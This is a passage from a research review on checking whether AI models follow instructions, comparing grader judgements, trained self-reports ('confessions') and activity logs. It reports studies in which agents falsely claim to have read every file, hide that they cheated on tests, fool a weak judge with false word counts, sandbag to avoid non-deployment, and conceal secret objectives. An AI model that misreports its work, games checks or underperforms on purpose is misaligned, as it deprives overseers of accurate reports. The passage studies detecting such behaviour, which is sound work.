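Zhang's team checked the graders' disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights. In two cases, both verdicts had some support in the rules. In the first, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. o3 passed the response because nothing in it was false, while Claude failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. In the second, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model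 declined. Gemini passed the refusal under a rule that allows polite pushback, but Claude failed it under an exception that lets users transform their own material.

People agree much more about explicit constraints. Lee and colleagues had three annotators label the same responses for MCJudgeBench, and the annotators' kappa was 0.88. The comparison is imperfect because one study used people and the other used models on requests designed to be hard. Still, it suggests that there is usually a right answer about whether a text has exactly two sentences, but often no right answer about whether it is objective.

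High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that an instruction had only one meaning. *CompOrca* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed on 96.7% of 150 examples while labelling training data for compliance. Their codebook counted a reply that a question can't be answered as compliant only if the request listed that option. A codebook with the opposite rule might have produced just as much agreement. Checking compliance with a program produces no record of disagreement, even when the instruction is ambiguous.

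### Noticing a conflict and telling the user

Even if graders can't agree on the right answer, a model could at least tell the user that there is a problem. ConInstruct tests whether models notice contradictions and whether they mention them. The researchers added conflicting constraints to 100 detailed writing instructions. One instruction asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten.

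When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 achieved an F1 of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 87.3%. About half of the instructions contained one, so Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better than a model that always answered "yes", which would score about 67%. But when the models had to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o responded without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them most often, but in only 45% of cases, made up of 36% where it asked the user what to do and 9% where it chose for itself and said so.

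ConInstruct treats asking as the best behaviour here, which is the reverse of IHEval's rule. The two benchmarks are compatible because IHEval's instructions differ in rank and ConInstruct's don't. Under OpenAI's rule that the later of two equal instructions prevails, the email should have at least ten sentences, which a program could check. That rule is reasonable for a customer who changes their mind halfway through a conversation, but less so for one who mistakenly includes a contradiction in a single message.

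Later work found that models also leave conflicts unmentioned in other settings. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models a system prompt that assigned two opposed personas equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When asked whether the personas were compatible, the models raised a conflict or tension in 96% of responses. When given an ordinary task, such as advising somebody whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, they mentioned no tension in half of their responses. In 45% of responses, the model took one side. Among responses that looked like compromises, 35% still leaned towards one persona.

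Direct questions can exaggerate what models recognise, so the models may not have known about the problem they left unmentioned. All eight pairs of personas were opposed, so a model that reported tension in every pair it saw would have done just as well. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) included clear questions as well as ambiguous ones such as "Who played Annie?", which depends on the film version. The ten older models it tested often recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent skill was a habit of answering "ambiguous". When the models were simply answering the questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of responses to ambiguous ones.

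Mentioning a conflict is also different from resolving it correctly. In the breakdown Balp-Straffon and colleagues give for five models, between 0.3% and 15.2% of each model's responses commented on a clash between system and user instructions. Gemma 4 31B, whose obedience rose most when an instruction came through the system channel, commented in only 4.1% of responses. Gemma 3 27B often pointed out the conflict without reliably following the system message.

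It is easy to get models to ask for clarification, but they then ask too often. With a prompt from He et al., GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of conflicting instructions, up from 1%, but it also asked about 40% of instructions that had no conflict. Across four models, the rate of needless questions ranged from 22% to 53%.

### Grading without a single right answer

One remedy is to accept more than one verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare the usual method, in which people must pick one rating, with one in which they select every rating they consider reasonable. Suppose ten people grade the 130-word reply against the instruction to be brief. Four think it clearly complies, and six think either verdict is reasonable. If those six all choose "violates" when they have to pick one, then, leaving aside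 careless mistakes, the share of votes for "violates" is

P(choose "violates" | accept both) × P(accept both) + P(accept only "violates") = 1 × 0.6 + 0 = 0.6

Six of the ten people chose "violates", so the majority vote records a violation, even though all ten would have accepted "complies". If those six had chosen "complies" instead, the vote would have been unanimous for compliance without anyone changing their opinion. Their choice between two labels they found acceptable would also determine whether a model's report that its reply was brief counted as correct.

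The choice of method can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, and found that the judge selected using standard methods performed 34% worse than the judge selected using a method that allows for several correct ratings. The size of the effect may differ for instruction following. Allowing for several correct ratings also takes more work, because people must consider every option, and existing datasets mostly record a single choice.

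Accepting more answers also makes a test easier to pass. *GrowLoop* (2026), a system for grading conversations, requires its grader to match human experts where they agree, but only to stay within the range of reasonable opinion where they don't. The experts were unanimous on only about half of the responses, so the looser standard applies to much of the test. Someone also still has to decide which opinions are reasonable.

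Another remedy is to publish the disagreement. Reporting that six people out of ten failed a reply is more informative than reporting only "fail". In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, mostly because of factors such as length, format or an unclear request. For example, when told to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described what it was and another displayed a command prompt. Language models used as judges still picked a winner when people disagreed, and unduly penalised responses that asked for clarification.

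This requires several people to rate each response, which is expensive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also propose finding the divisive prompts and removing them from benchmarks that use model judges. That makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also removes some of the unclear requests that real users send.

Researchers can also test whether a model asks clarifying questions only when it needs to. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lack a detail such as an item's colour. Because the researchers know which tasks they altered, they can score both needed and needless questions. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to ask such questions. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. Both measures matter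 because other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how often they decided correctly.

A further test is whether the agent asks the right question and uses the answer. *When and What to Ask* (2026) tests this by turning ordinary question sets into conversations with checkpoints. Another model usually plays the user, and a more forthcoming user will make the same agent look better. Huang's team used results from complete tasks instead of simulated answers partly to avoid this bias. Deleting a detail is also an imperfect way to create ambiguity, because a shopper who doesn't mention colour may not care about it and would then find the question annoying.

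Unlike benchmark designers, the travel company can change the instruction. It could replace "brief" with "under 100 words" and add that replies may quote French phrases. Disagreement between graders shows which sentences need rewriting, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues recommend using it this way for developers' specifications. But these changes make the system message longer and add constraints, and Vasileva's results suggest that models will then follow each constraint less reliably.

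## The case for using a model's own report

A customer tells the travel company's model that they are bringing a bicycle, would rather not change trains in Lyon, and want an answer they can read to their mother over the phone. Nobody at the company has written a program or checklist to test for these wishes. But to answer, the model has to work out what the customer wants, so the company could ask it to list those wishes and say which ones its reply meets. The report would add only a few hundred words to the output.

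Unforeseen instructions like these are a bigger problem for programs than for LLM judges, because a judge can write its own checklist from the conversation, much as Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the checklists for ComplexIF. The argument for asking the model itself is its access to how the answer was produced. Barak and colleagues point out that the reporting model has the same weights as the model that answered, and can draw on the internal activations from when it wrote the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. For example, a reply that gives a departure time of 10:04 reads the same whether the model took that time from the timetable or guessed it, but the processing behind it is different. The OpenAI team has not measured how much this access helps.

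There is some evidence that self-reports can reveal things nobody thought to look for. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examines models that picked up a broad bad habit from narrow training examples. Some of their reports only paraphrased the examples ("I can say that moon is made of cheese"), but others described the general habit ("I give false information"). Descriptions of the habit are more useful, because a developer can already read the training examples.

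Untrained models don't always detect whether they complied, and may grade their own work leniently. The main proposals are therefore to train models to report honestly.

### A second output with its own reward

OpenAI calls its version of the self-report a confession. It is a second output in which the model reports whether it met each objective, like the one that came with the chef's letter in the opening section. The model also reports uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls. For example, when a customer asks on a Wednesday for trains "next Friday", the model might report that it took the customer to mean the later of two Fridays, information that a pass-or-fail grade can't convey.

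During training, a judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward does not affect the reward for the main answer. Barak and colleagues compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in. The model keeps any reward it received for a bad answer, even if it confesses. If admitting a fault lowered that reward, training would teach the model to hide its faults.

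The judge doesn't need to know the correct answer to the original task, so OpenAI can add confessions to any of its ordinary training tasks. This matters because a model that practised confessing only on special honesty tests might learn to be honest only when a situation looks like a test.

### Why honesty might be the easier way to earn the reward

Barak's team argues that a model has more incentive to be honest in its confessions than in its answers, though they accept that it could learn to fool the judges of both. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task. It has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake one, so cheating has the higher expected reward. When it then has to confess, it may again fool the judge half the time if it denies having cheated. But it can also show exactly how it cheated, and if the judge accepts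 that admission more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward.

In general, honesty earns more if

P(judge accepts the report | honest admission) > P(judge accepts the report | false denial)

The judge can therefore be quite inaccurate, as long as it accepts admissions more often than denials. The OpenAI team expects it to do so because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. For example, a judge that wouldn't otherwise count the words in a chef's letter can still count those in one sentence when the model confesses that the sentence is a word short.

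The argument's weak point is the 50% chance of getting away with a denial, which depends on how visible the fault is. Suppose the travel company's model guessed the 10:04 departure, and the judge can't see whether it opened the timetable. The judge might accept a false denial 98% of the time but an honest admission only 95% of the time, because it sometimes misunderstands or doubts the explanation. Denial would then earn slightly more reward, and training would encourage it. The argument works best for faults that a judge had a fair chance of finding anyway. Barak and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that blatant, intentional misbehaviour should be the easiest to prove in a confession.

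A model could also admit only a minor fault. A confession that it went four words over the limit is true and easy to check, and a judge that missed the guessed departure time might give the confession full marks. Developers could reduce this problem by rewarding models more for admitting their most serious fault, but the judge would still have to recognise how serious it was.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the Alignment Research Center's work on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, raises an older version of this worry. If the true answer and the answer the questioner believes are always the same in training, then training doesn't favor telling the truth over telling people what they already think. A confession can sometimes separate the two, because the model can present evidence that changes the judge's mind. That works for a miscounted sentence, but less well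 for a fault the judge couldn't understand even after an explanation.

The argument also depends on the model knowing what it did wrong. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek models cheated in 65% to 86% of episodes. They identified the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. Training could therefore bring out a lot of information that ordinary reports omit. However, when the researchers added a sentence giving the specification priority, there was no cheating in any of 280 further episodes, so some of the cheating may have come from uncertainty about which instruction ranked higher.

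Other agents showed less awareness. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs where they exploited one. In 43% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a success. In another 17%, it questioned whether its method was valid. In most of the rest, it discussed only general concerns such as overfitting or showed no awareness of a problem. Honesty training would do little to improve the report from a run where the agent really hadn't noticed the problem.

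Ordinary reports also tend to be less candid when the agent has cheated, which is when candour matters most. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 44 model versions on tasks where instructions and tests conflict. After correcting for errors in its keyword search, it estimates that about 83% of final reports mentioned the conflict when the agent hadn't cheated and about 51% when it had, so leaving it out was nearly three times as common after cheating. Among runs without cheating, newer versions mentioned the conflict more often than older ones.

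### What confession training changed

The chef's letter comes from an experiment that Barak and colleagues designed to give cheating an advantage. A weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The judge was bad at counting, so the model being trained learned to fool it with false word counts like those in the letter. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the word-count requirements. But the confessions about such answers became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%, even though the same weak judge was rewarding them.

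The confessions were highly accurate for compliant answers as well as failed ones, so their accuracy on failed answers can't be explained by a model that always confesses to failure. Being accurate on both gives a report of "complied" a high likelihood ratio.

This is the best evidence for the argument about incentives, because the same judge assessed the answers poorly but the confessions well enough. But word counts are easy to verify once somebody points to the right sentence, so the experiment tests the argument where it should work best. Barak and colleagues also don't report a comparison in which the model learned the same trick without confession training, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from rewarding honesty.

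The team later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, using tests that differed from the training tasks. Each test had its own definition of bad behaviour, and a separate judge sorted the confessions into five categories. Here they are applied to the guessed departure time:

| Category of confession | Example | Correct if the model |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that the behaviour made it fail an objective | "Times must come from the timetable: did not comply, because 10:04 was a guess" | Guessed |
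| Mentions the behaviour, but not as a failure | "Complied", with a note elsewhere that 10:04 was a guess | |
| Is unsure whether it happened | "It is unclear whether 10:04 came from the timetable" | |
| Doesn't mention it | Covers only language and length | Did not guess |
| Denies it | "All times came from the timetable" | Did not guess |

After training, the model admitted a failed objective more often when the bad behaviour had occurred, mostly in place of unsure answers. This helps a company decide which replies to inspect. Training made little difference when the behaviour hadn't occurred, since the model's confessions were already mostly correct, which suggests that the model hadn't simply become readier to confess to anything. But the drop in unsure answers could reflect more careful checking as well as greater honesty, and the five categories don't separate these explanations.

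Results varied between tests, and the confessions seemed to get worse on one that looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. The researchers told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. When they read the apparent failures, they found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. This makes the regression look less serious, but the confessions still left out the model's reason for answering wrongly. A self-report was supposed to supply that reason, which is much harder to establish from outside than whether an answer is wrong.

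### Training a model to admit mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method called self-report fine-tuning, which needs no judge to score the reports during training. They had GPT-4.1 write 385 high-school questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each training example was a short conversation in which the model gave one of the answers, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly. Training on these 770 examples taught GPT-4.1 to make mistakes as well as admit them. On new questions of the same kind, it gave false answers 39% of the time and correctly reported whether its answer was true 96% of the time.

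The researchers then gave the model much longer tasks, in which the system message set an objective and told the model to keep it secret. In one task, the model arranged travel for conference visitors while trying to put at least 90% of their flights on American Airlines, which cost far more. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had any hidden goals. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one, so its F1 score was zero. The trained model scored 0.98 and claimed a hidden goal in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Under further questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

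This is a lot of transfer from school questions, and it extended to broader questions about whether the model was being transparent and following its Model Spec. Transfer was weakest for questions about harm. Li and colleagues note that booking expensive flights isn't obviously harmful, and suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to describe themselves as harmful. Starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking for details worked better than starting with an open question.

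For measuring compliance, though, the 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the correct answer depended on whether the model had received a secret objective, regardless of whether it had carried it out. Success rates on the secret objectives ranged from 45% to 100%, so models often received an objective without achieving it. The model could answer correctly just by rereading its system message. The travel company already knows what its system message contains and wants to know whether the reply followed it.

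Confessing also meant disobeying the system message, which required secrecy, so the training may have made the model less obedient as well as more honest. In a separate test where system and user instructions conflicted, compliance with the system message fell from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues traced the drop to the training on false answers. They think the weaker obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause, and they recommend future tests in which honesty doesn't require breaking an instruction.

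This kind of side effect is possible whenever one set of weights both answers and reports. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer, so that training the adapter can't change the answer. But the reporter then no longer has exactly the same weights as the model it reports on, which weakens the argument from access a little.

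### What the training teaches

Two further experiments by Li and colleagues help explain why their method worked. In the first, they trained the model only on the admissions, not on the false answers. Its confessions became much less reliable on two of the four tasks, and it revealed no details of its objectives on any of them. The original model could already admit mistakes on school questions almost perfectly, so training it to do so in conversations where it hadn't learned to lie probably changed little.

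The other experiment used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer each time. The researchers trained one version to call that answer false, which was correct, and another to call it true, which matched what the model seemed to believe. The second version confessed to hidden objectives far more often than the first. Its tendency to say what it believes apparently carried over to new settings. That is a good definition of honesty, but under it a sincere report can still be wrong.

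Other researchers found much less transfer. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 true and false statements by open models in 12 settings. They trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" and similar questions about another AI. On the types of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Training on other kinds of lie hardly helped the models detect sandbagging.

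The difference between the two studies may come from what the models had to report. A secret objective is written in the conversation, where the model can read it, but some of the lies in the second study concerned the cause of an answer. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that the starred option was correct, and it then chose a wrong starred option and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to such causes, in which case no amount of training on self-reports would help. Their labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

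The same study casts doubt on the value of privileged access. Models of every size detected lies better when asked whether an AI in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. The formats differed, though. The simplest third-person question allowed a written explanation and a score from 1 to 100, while the simplest self-report had to be a single letter. Still, if access to its own processing gave a model a large advantage, that advantage should have shown up here.

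Li's team did find a smaller sign that a model may report better on its own work. When the trained model answered questions about the original GPT-4.1's transcripts instead of its own, it detected slightly fewer hidden objectives, recovered fewer details and was more easily misled by a decoy objective in the prompt. It still did far better than the original model, so much of the useful information must have been in the text of the transcripts.

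### Mistakes and omissions that honesty doesn't fix

Barak and colleagues found that confessions fail more often when a model broke an instruction because it was confused than when it did so intentionally. This is reassuring about deception but limits the use of confessions for measuring compliance, because many ordinary failures look like confusion. If the travel company's model miscounts its 104-word reply as 98 words, it will honestly report that it complied. The same applies if it has lost track of a rule or got wrong which instruction ranks higher. A confession is most useful when the model has detected a problem but not mentioned it in the reply.

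Confessions also report a failure only after it has happened. Self-report fine-tuning didn't significantly change how often GPT-4.1 achieved its secret objectives. A company could use the reports to hold back or rewrite a bad reply, but would need another method to reduce the number of bad replies.

The OpenAI team concedes that a fixed form can miss problems nobody thought to ask about. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, has no fixed form and can include things nobody expected. In an initial comparison, a monitor with confessions was often worse at detecting properties of a model's behaviour than one with the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases. Many of the tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which a list of objectives isn't designed to reveal. Barak and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary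 and note that confessions also work for models that write no chain of thought.

Adding an open-ended box to the form may not be enough. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol logs of an agent's work that ended with a user's question. Answering it required data from a search that had never returned. The model had to answer and then fill in a record with a section for anything unresolved. It had no special training with such records.

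When the search had not returned, the record included a statement that nothing was unresolved in 71 of 100 logs. In matching logs where the search had returned, the record included that statement in 99 of 100. The likelihood ratio was therefore only about 1.4, so the statement was almost no evidence that the search had returned. Admissions of missing data were much more informative, appearing in the records for 29 of the incomplete logs and none of the complete ones.

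But readers learned little new from the admissions. In a second run, 30 records mentioned the missing data, and in every case the answer had mentioned it too. In the 70 cases where the answer left it out, the record also omitted it. This was one model in one scenario, and it had no confession training, which might improve the results. The model could apparently detect the missing data, because when Rocchia asked it directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 incomplete logs tested. But a model that always answered yes would have done the same, and somebody had to suspect missing data to ask.

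## The case for relying on records of what the model did

In Rocchia's experiment, the log contained a search with no result after it, so a short program could have found the failure without anyone asking the model. Some researchers would rely on records like this and give little weight to the model's own account, especially when an instruction concerns how to do the work.

Suppose the travel company tells its model to open the live timetable before giving any departure time. A correct time in the reply doesn't show whether the model followed the instruction. The software around the model can record whether it did, because that software has to fetch the timetable whenever the model requests it.

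The model doesn't write this record, so the evidence doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge. Confessions fail more often when a model was confused, but whether the model lied, forgot or misread the instruction, the log shows that it never opened the timetable. The company can also run this check on every reply, including those it had no reason to suspect.

An agent can get a good result while breaking an instruction about method. *OctoBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, starts from this problem, since a program may pass its tests even though the agent broke a higher-ranked rule while writing it. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a user wanted to return a cabinet and have the email with the return label forwarded to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file with the label's filename,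 emailed it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent wrongly got the higher score on the usual measure, task completion.

### Twelve models and five file reviews

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, published in September 2026, to compare agents' accounts of their work with their logs on long but feasible tasks. In each task, the agent has to write a short report based on a large collection of files, in which the researchers planted one to four defects.

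| Task | Files | Example of a planted defect |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check on a payments service | 221 | A batch request checks permission only for the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
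| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Eight commercial models worked in their own companies' command-line tools, and four open-weight models worked in Anthropic's Claude Code. Every collection is small enough for each commercial model to take in at once, so lack of room doesn't explain why those models left files unread. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

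The test of whether an agent read a file is very lenient. A program finds the lines that appear in that file and nowhere else in the collection, and counts the file as touched if even one of them appears in a tool's output, however long the file is. The filename alone isn't enough. The test also counts reading by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent can give part of the work to.

Even by this standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 then placed each of those runs in one of three categories, given the agent's final reply, any report the agent had saved, and the lists of touched and untouched files.

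| Category | Incomplete runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of a complete review | 409 (52.8%) | Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading them all in full |
| Silence about the gap | 213 (27.5%) | GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but didn't mention that it had left 85 unopened |
| Admission | 152 (19.6%) | Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and pointed out the main group it hadn't read |

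Smyth's team counts the first two categories as misleading, which gives the headline figure of 80.4%. The judge assessed each run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of runs. Where its verdicts varied, the difference was mostly over whether a run was a false claim or a silence, which doesn't affect the headline figure. The judge could still make the same mistake eight times, but comparing a statement with a list of files is much easier than assessing tact.

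The figure for false claims is less open to dispute than the figure for misleading reports. The researchers acknowledge that an agent asked for a one-page brief on a billing service's security could reasonably search for the risky parts and skip the rest. Silence about the other files would not mislead a reader who expected that approach. But the prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review, so silence is hard to excuse. If an agent says it read all 240 proofs when it did not, the statement is false whatever the reader expected.

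### How much a claim of completeness is worth

Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Suppose that every agent that touched all the files also claimed to have done so. The share of such claims that were true would then be

366 ÷ (366 + 409) = 47%

This is an upper limit, because the judge didn't classify what agents wrote after complete reviews, and some of those agents probably made no such claim. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-luna read every line and described the areas it had covered, but didn't say it had read every file. The likelihood ratio of a claim is at most 1 ÷ 0.528, or about 1.9, which is just below the range that counts as weak evidence by the medical rule of thumb. Seeing the claim therefore raises the chance of a complete review from 32% to 47% at most.

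The limit varies widely between models:

| Model | Runs touching every file | Misleading, among incomplete runs | False claim, among incomplete runs | Most that claims could be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65.0% | 51.7% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75.5% | 73.6% | 55% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 75.6% | 9.8% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 82.7% | 64.0% | 34% |
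| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85.0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 94.9% | 57.6% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96.2% | 56.4% | 33% |

Grok-4.6 rarely touched every file, but it also rarely claimed that it had. Usually it just didn't mention the files it had missed. An explicit claim from Grok may therefore be more reliable than one from Claude Opus 5, the least misleading model overall. But the Grok figure is based on only 18 complete runs and eight false claims.

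The three GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI released them after it had reported reducing false claims in an earlier model by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. This suggests that the benefits of such training may not carry over far, but it doesn't test confessions, because nobody asked these agents for a second output with its own reward.

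Getting agents to review more files made their claims of completeness more reliable, but it did not make the agents more candid. In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required six of the models to use subagents or prohibited it. Agents touched every file in 258 of 600 runs without subagents and 405 of 600 with them. False claims of completeness fell from 207 to 98, so the maximum share of such claims that could be true rose from 55% to 81%. But among incomplete reviews, the share that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The upper limit on the likelihood ratio rose only from about 1.7 to 2.0, so claims became more trustworthy mainly because more reviews were complete.

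False claims also concealed real problems. Agents that made them missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But their readers knew to look further. These comparisons pool different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of reading. The logs allow a more direct comparison because they record which lines reached the agent. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when any were missing.

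The rates probably don't carry over to everyday use. The researchers designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they found that simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. AgentDecept, published a month later, checked agents' reports on everyday tasks such as shopping and email, and added pressures such as a threatening notice or a broken tool. Despite these pressures, among the runs its judge could decide, it found misleading reports in only 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 472 for Claude Opus 5. On OverclaimBench, Opus misled the reader in 36% of all its runs, including complete ones. One plausible reason for the difference is that many problems in AgentDecept produce an error message that the agent can report, whereas failing to open a file produces none.

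### Reports from ordinary programming work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, published in November, examined conversations between real developers and coding agents. They first looked for cases where a developer challenged a statement and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They compared 339 of these statements with the records of the work and sorted them into four categories, which can overlap:

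| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for silent audio, although no test had isolated it |
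| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new version "deployed and healthy" after a check that had examined the old one |

Most of these agents had done real work. In the first example, the tests passed and the push succeeded. A program that checked only whether the agent had run the tests and pushed its changes would have accepted the report. To find the error, someone had to compare where the changes went with where the developer wanted them.

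Cases that a user noticed and an agent admitted don't show how common the problem is, so Yang's team also annotated a random sample of 435 work reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37%. By comparison, agents misled the reader in 55% of all OverclaimBench runs. A higher rate is expected on OverclaimBench because it was built to be demanding, although Yang's 37% includes reports with only a single wrong detail. Yang's sample comes from developers who agreed to log their work in public repositories, and private company work may differ.

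The team also automated the comparison. Their detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, extracts the claims from a report and checks them against the record, using the categories above as a guide. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. Some of the detector's mistakes came from being too strict. For example, it flagged an agent's report that an installation command had created a file because nobody had checked afterwards, even though that command normally creates the file.

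A program can establish from a log that a command ran, but a person or a model usually still has to judge whether that justifies what the agent reported.

### Promises to follow a method

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested instructions about method more directly. The paper, published in May, introduced BS-Bench, in which a typical instruction is to read each of 50 files individually instead of processing them together with a batch tool. Its main measure is

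compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

The verbal rate is the share of sessions in which the model writes that it follows the procedure, and the actual rate is the share in which the log shows that it did. With the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and followed it in none. Across six models, the verbal rate was at least 90%, and no model read the files individually in any of 60 sessions.

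The zero is less striking once one looks at the wording. Shin gives the default as "check these files", which doesn't prohibit a batch tool, although the paper describes the underlying task as reading each file individually. Results changed greatly with other wordings. This table shows the share of files that each model read individually:

| Model | "Check these files" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "Do NOT batch read" |
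|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 70% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 100% | 90% |

Four of the six models mostly obeyed an explicit ban, so the default result doesn't show that models generally ignore instructions about method. The middle column is puzzling, because a deadline gives a model no obvious reason to read files one at a time. The prompts may have differed in ways the short labels don't convey. In another experiment, a single correction during the session made the models comply in all 30 default sessions.

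The stronger evidence comes from a task where models had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Shin told models to scan a document for personal information and mask it before analysing the rest, and they did so only 4% of the time. When told to record a reason for each decision, they complied 97% of the time. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards detailed reasons, which appear in the text, but not the order in which a model works. That fits the results, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

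The study has one author, and its main results come from models that several newer generations have replaced, so it should not be used to estimate how often current agents follow a procedure. OverclaimBench can't provide that estimate either, because it uses the same kind of log to measure something else. An agent that prints all 50 files with one command has touched every file by Smyth's standard but violated the instruction by Shin's, so someone has to decide which standard the user meant.

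### Can a reader detect the gap from the text?

Shin also makes a theoretical argument for logs. One theorem is meant to show that a gap is inevitable if training rewards text without observing actions. Two models that write "I read each file individually" get the same reward even if only one of them did, so the reward favors neither model. A model that always kept its promises would also get the maximum reward. To show that a gap is inevitable, the proof also has to assume that models tend to take shortcuts, which is plausible but has to be established by experiment. Shin accepts that the theorem doesn't cover training in which a grader examines the log.

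The other theorem is bolder. It concludes that no person or model, "present or future", can detect the gap from text alone. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let B be what the model did, Y the text it wrote, and f(Y) a verdict that somebody reaches by reading the text. Then

I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that a reader can't extract more information about behaviour than the text contains. It doesn't follow that the text contains none.

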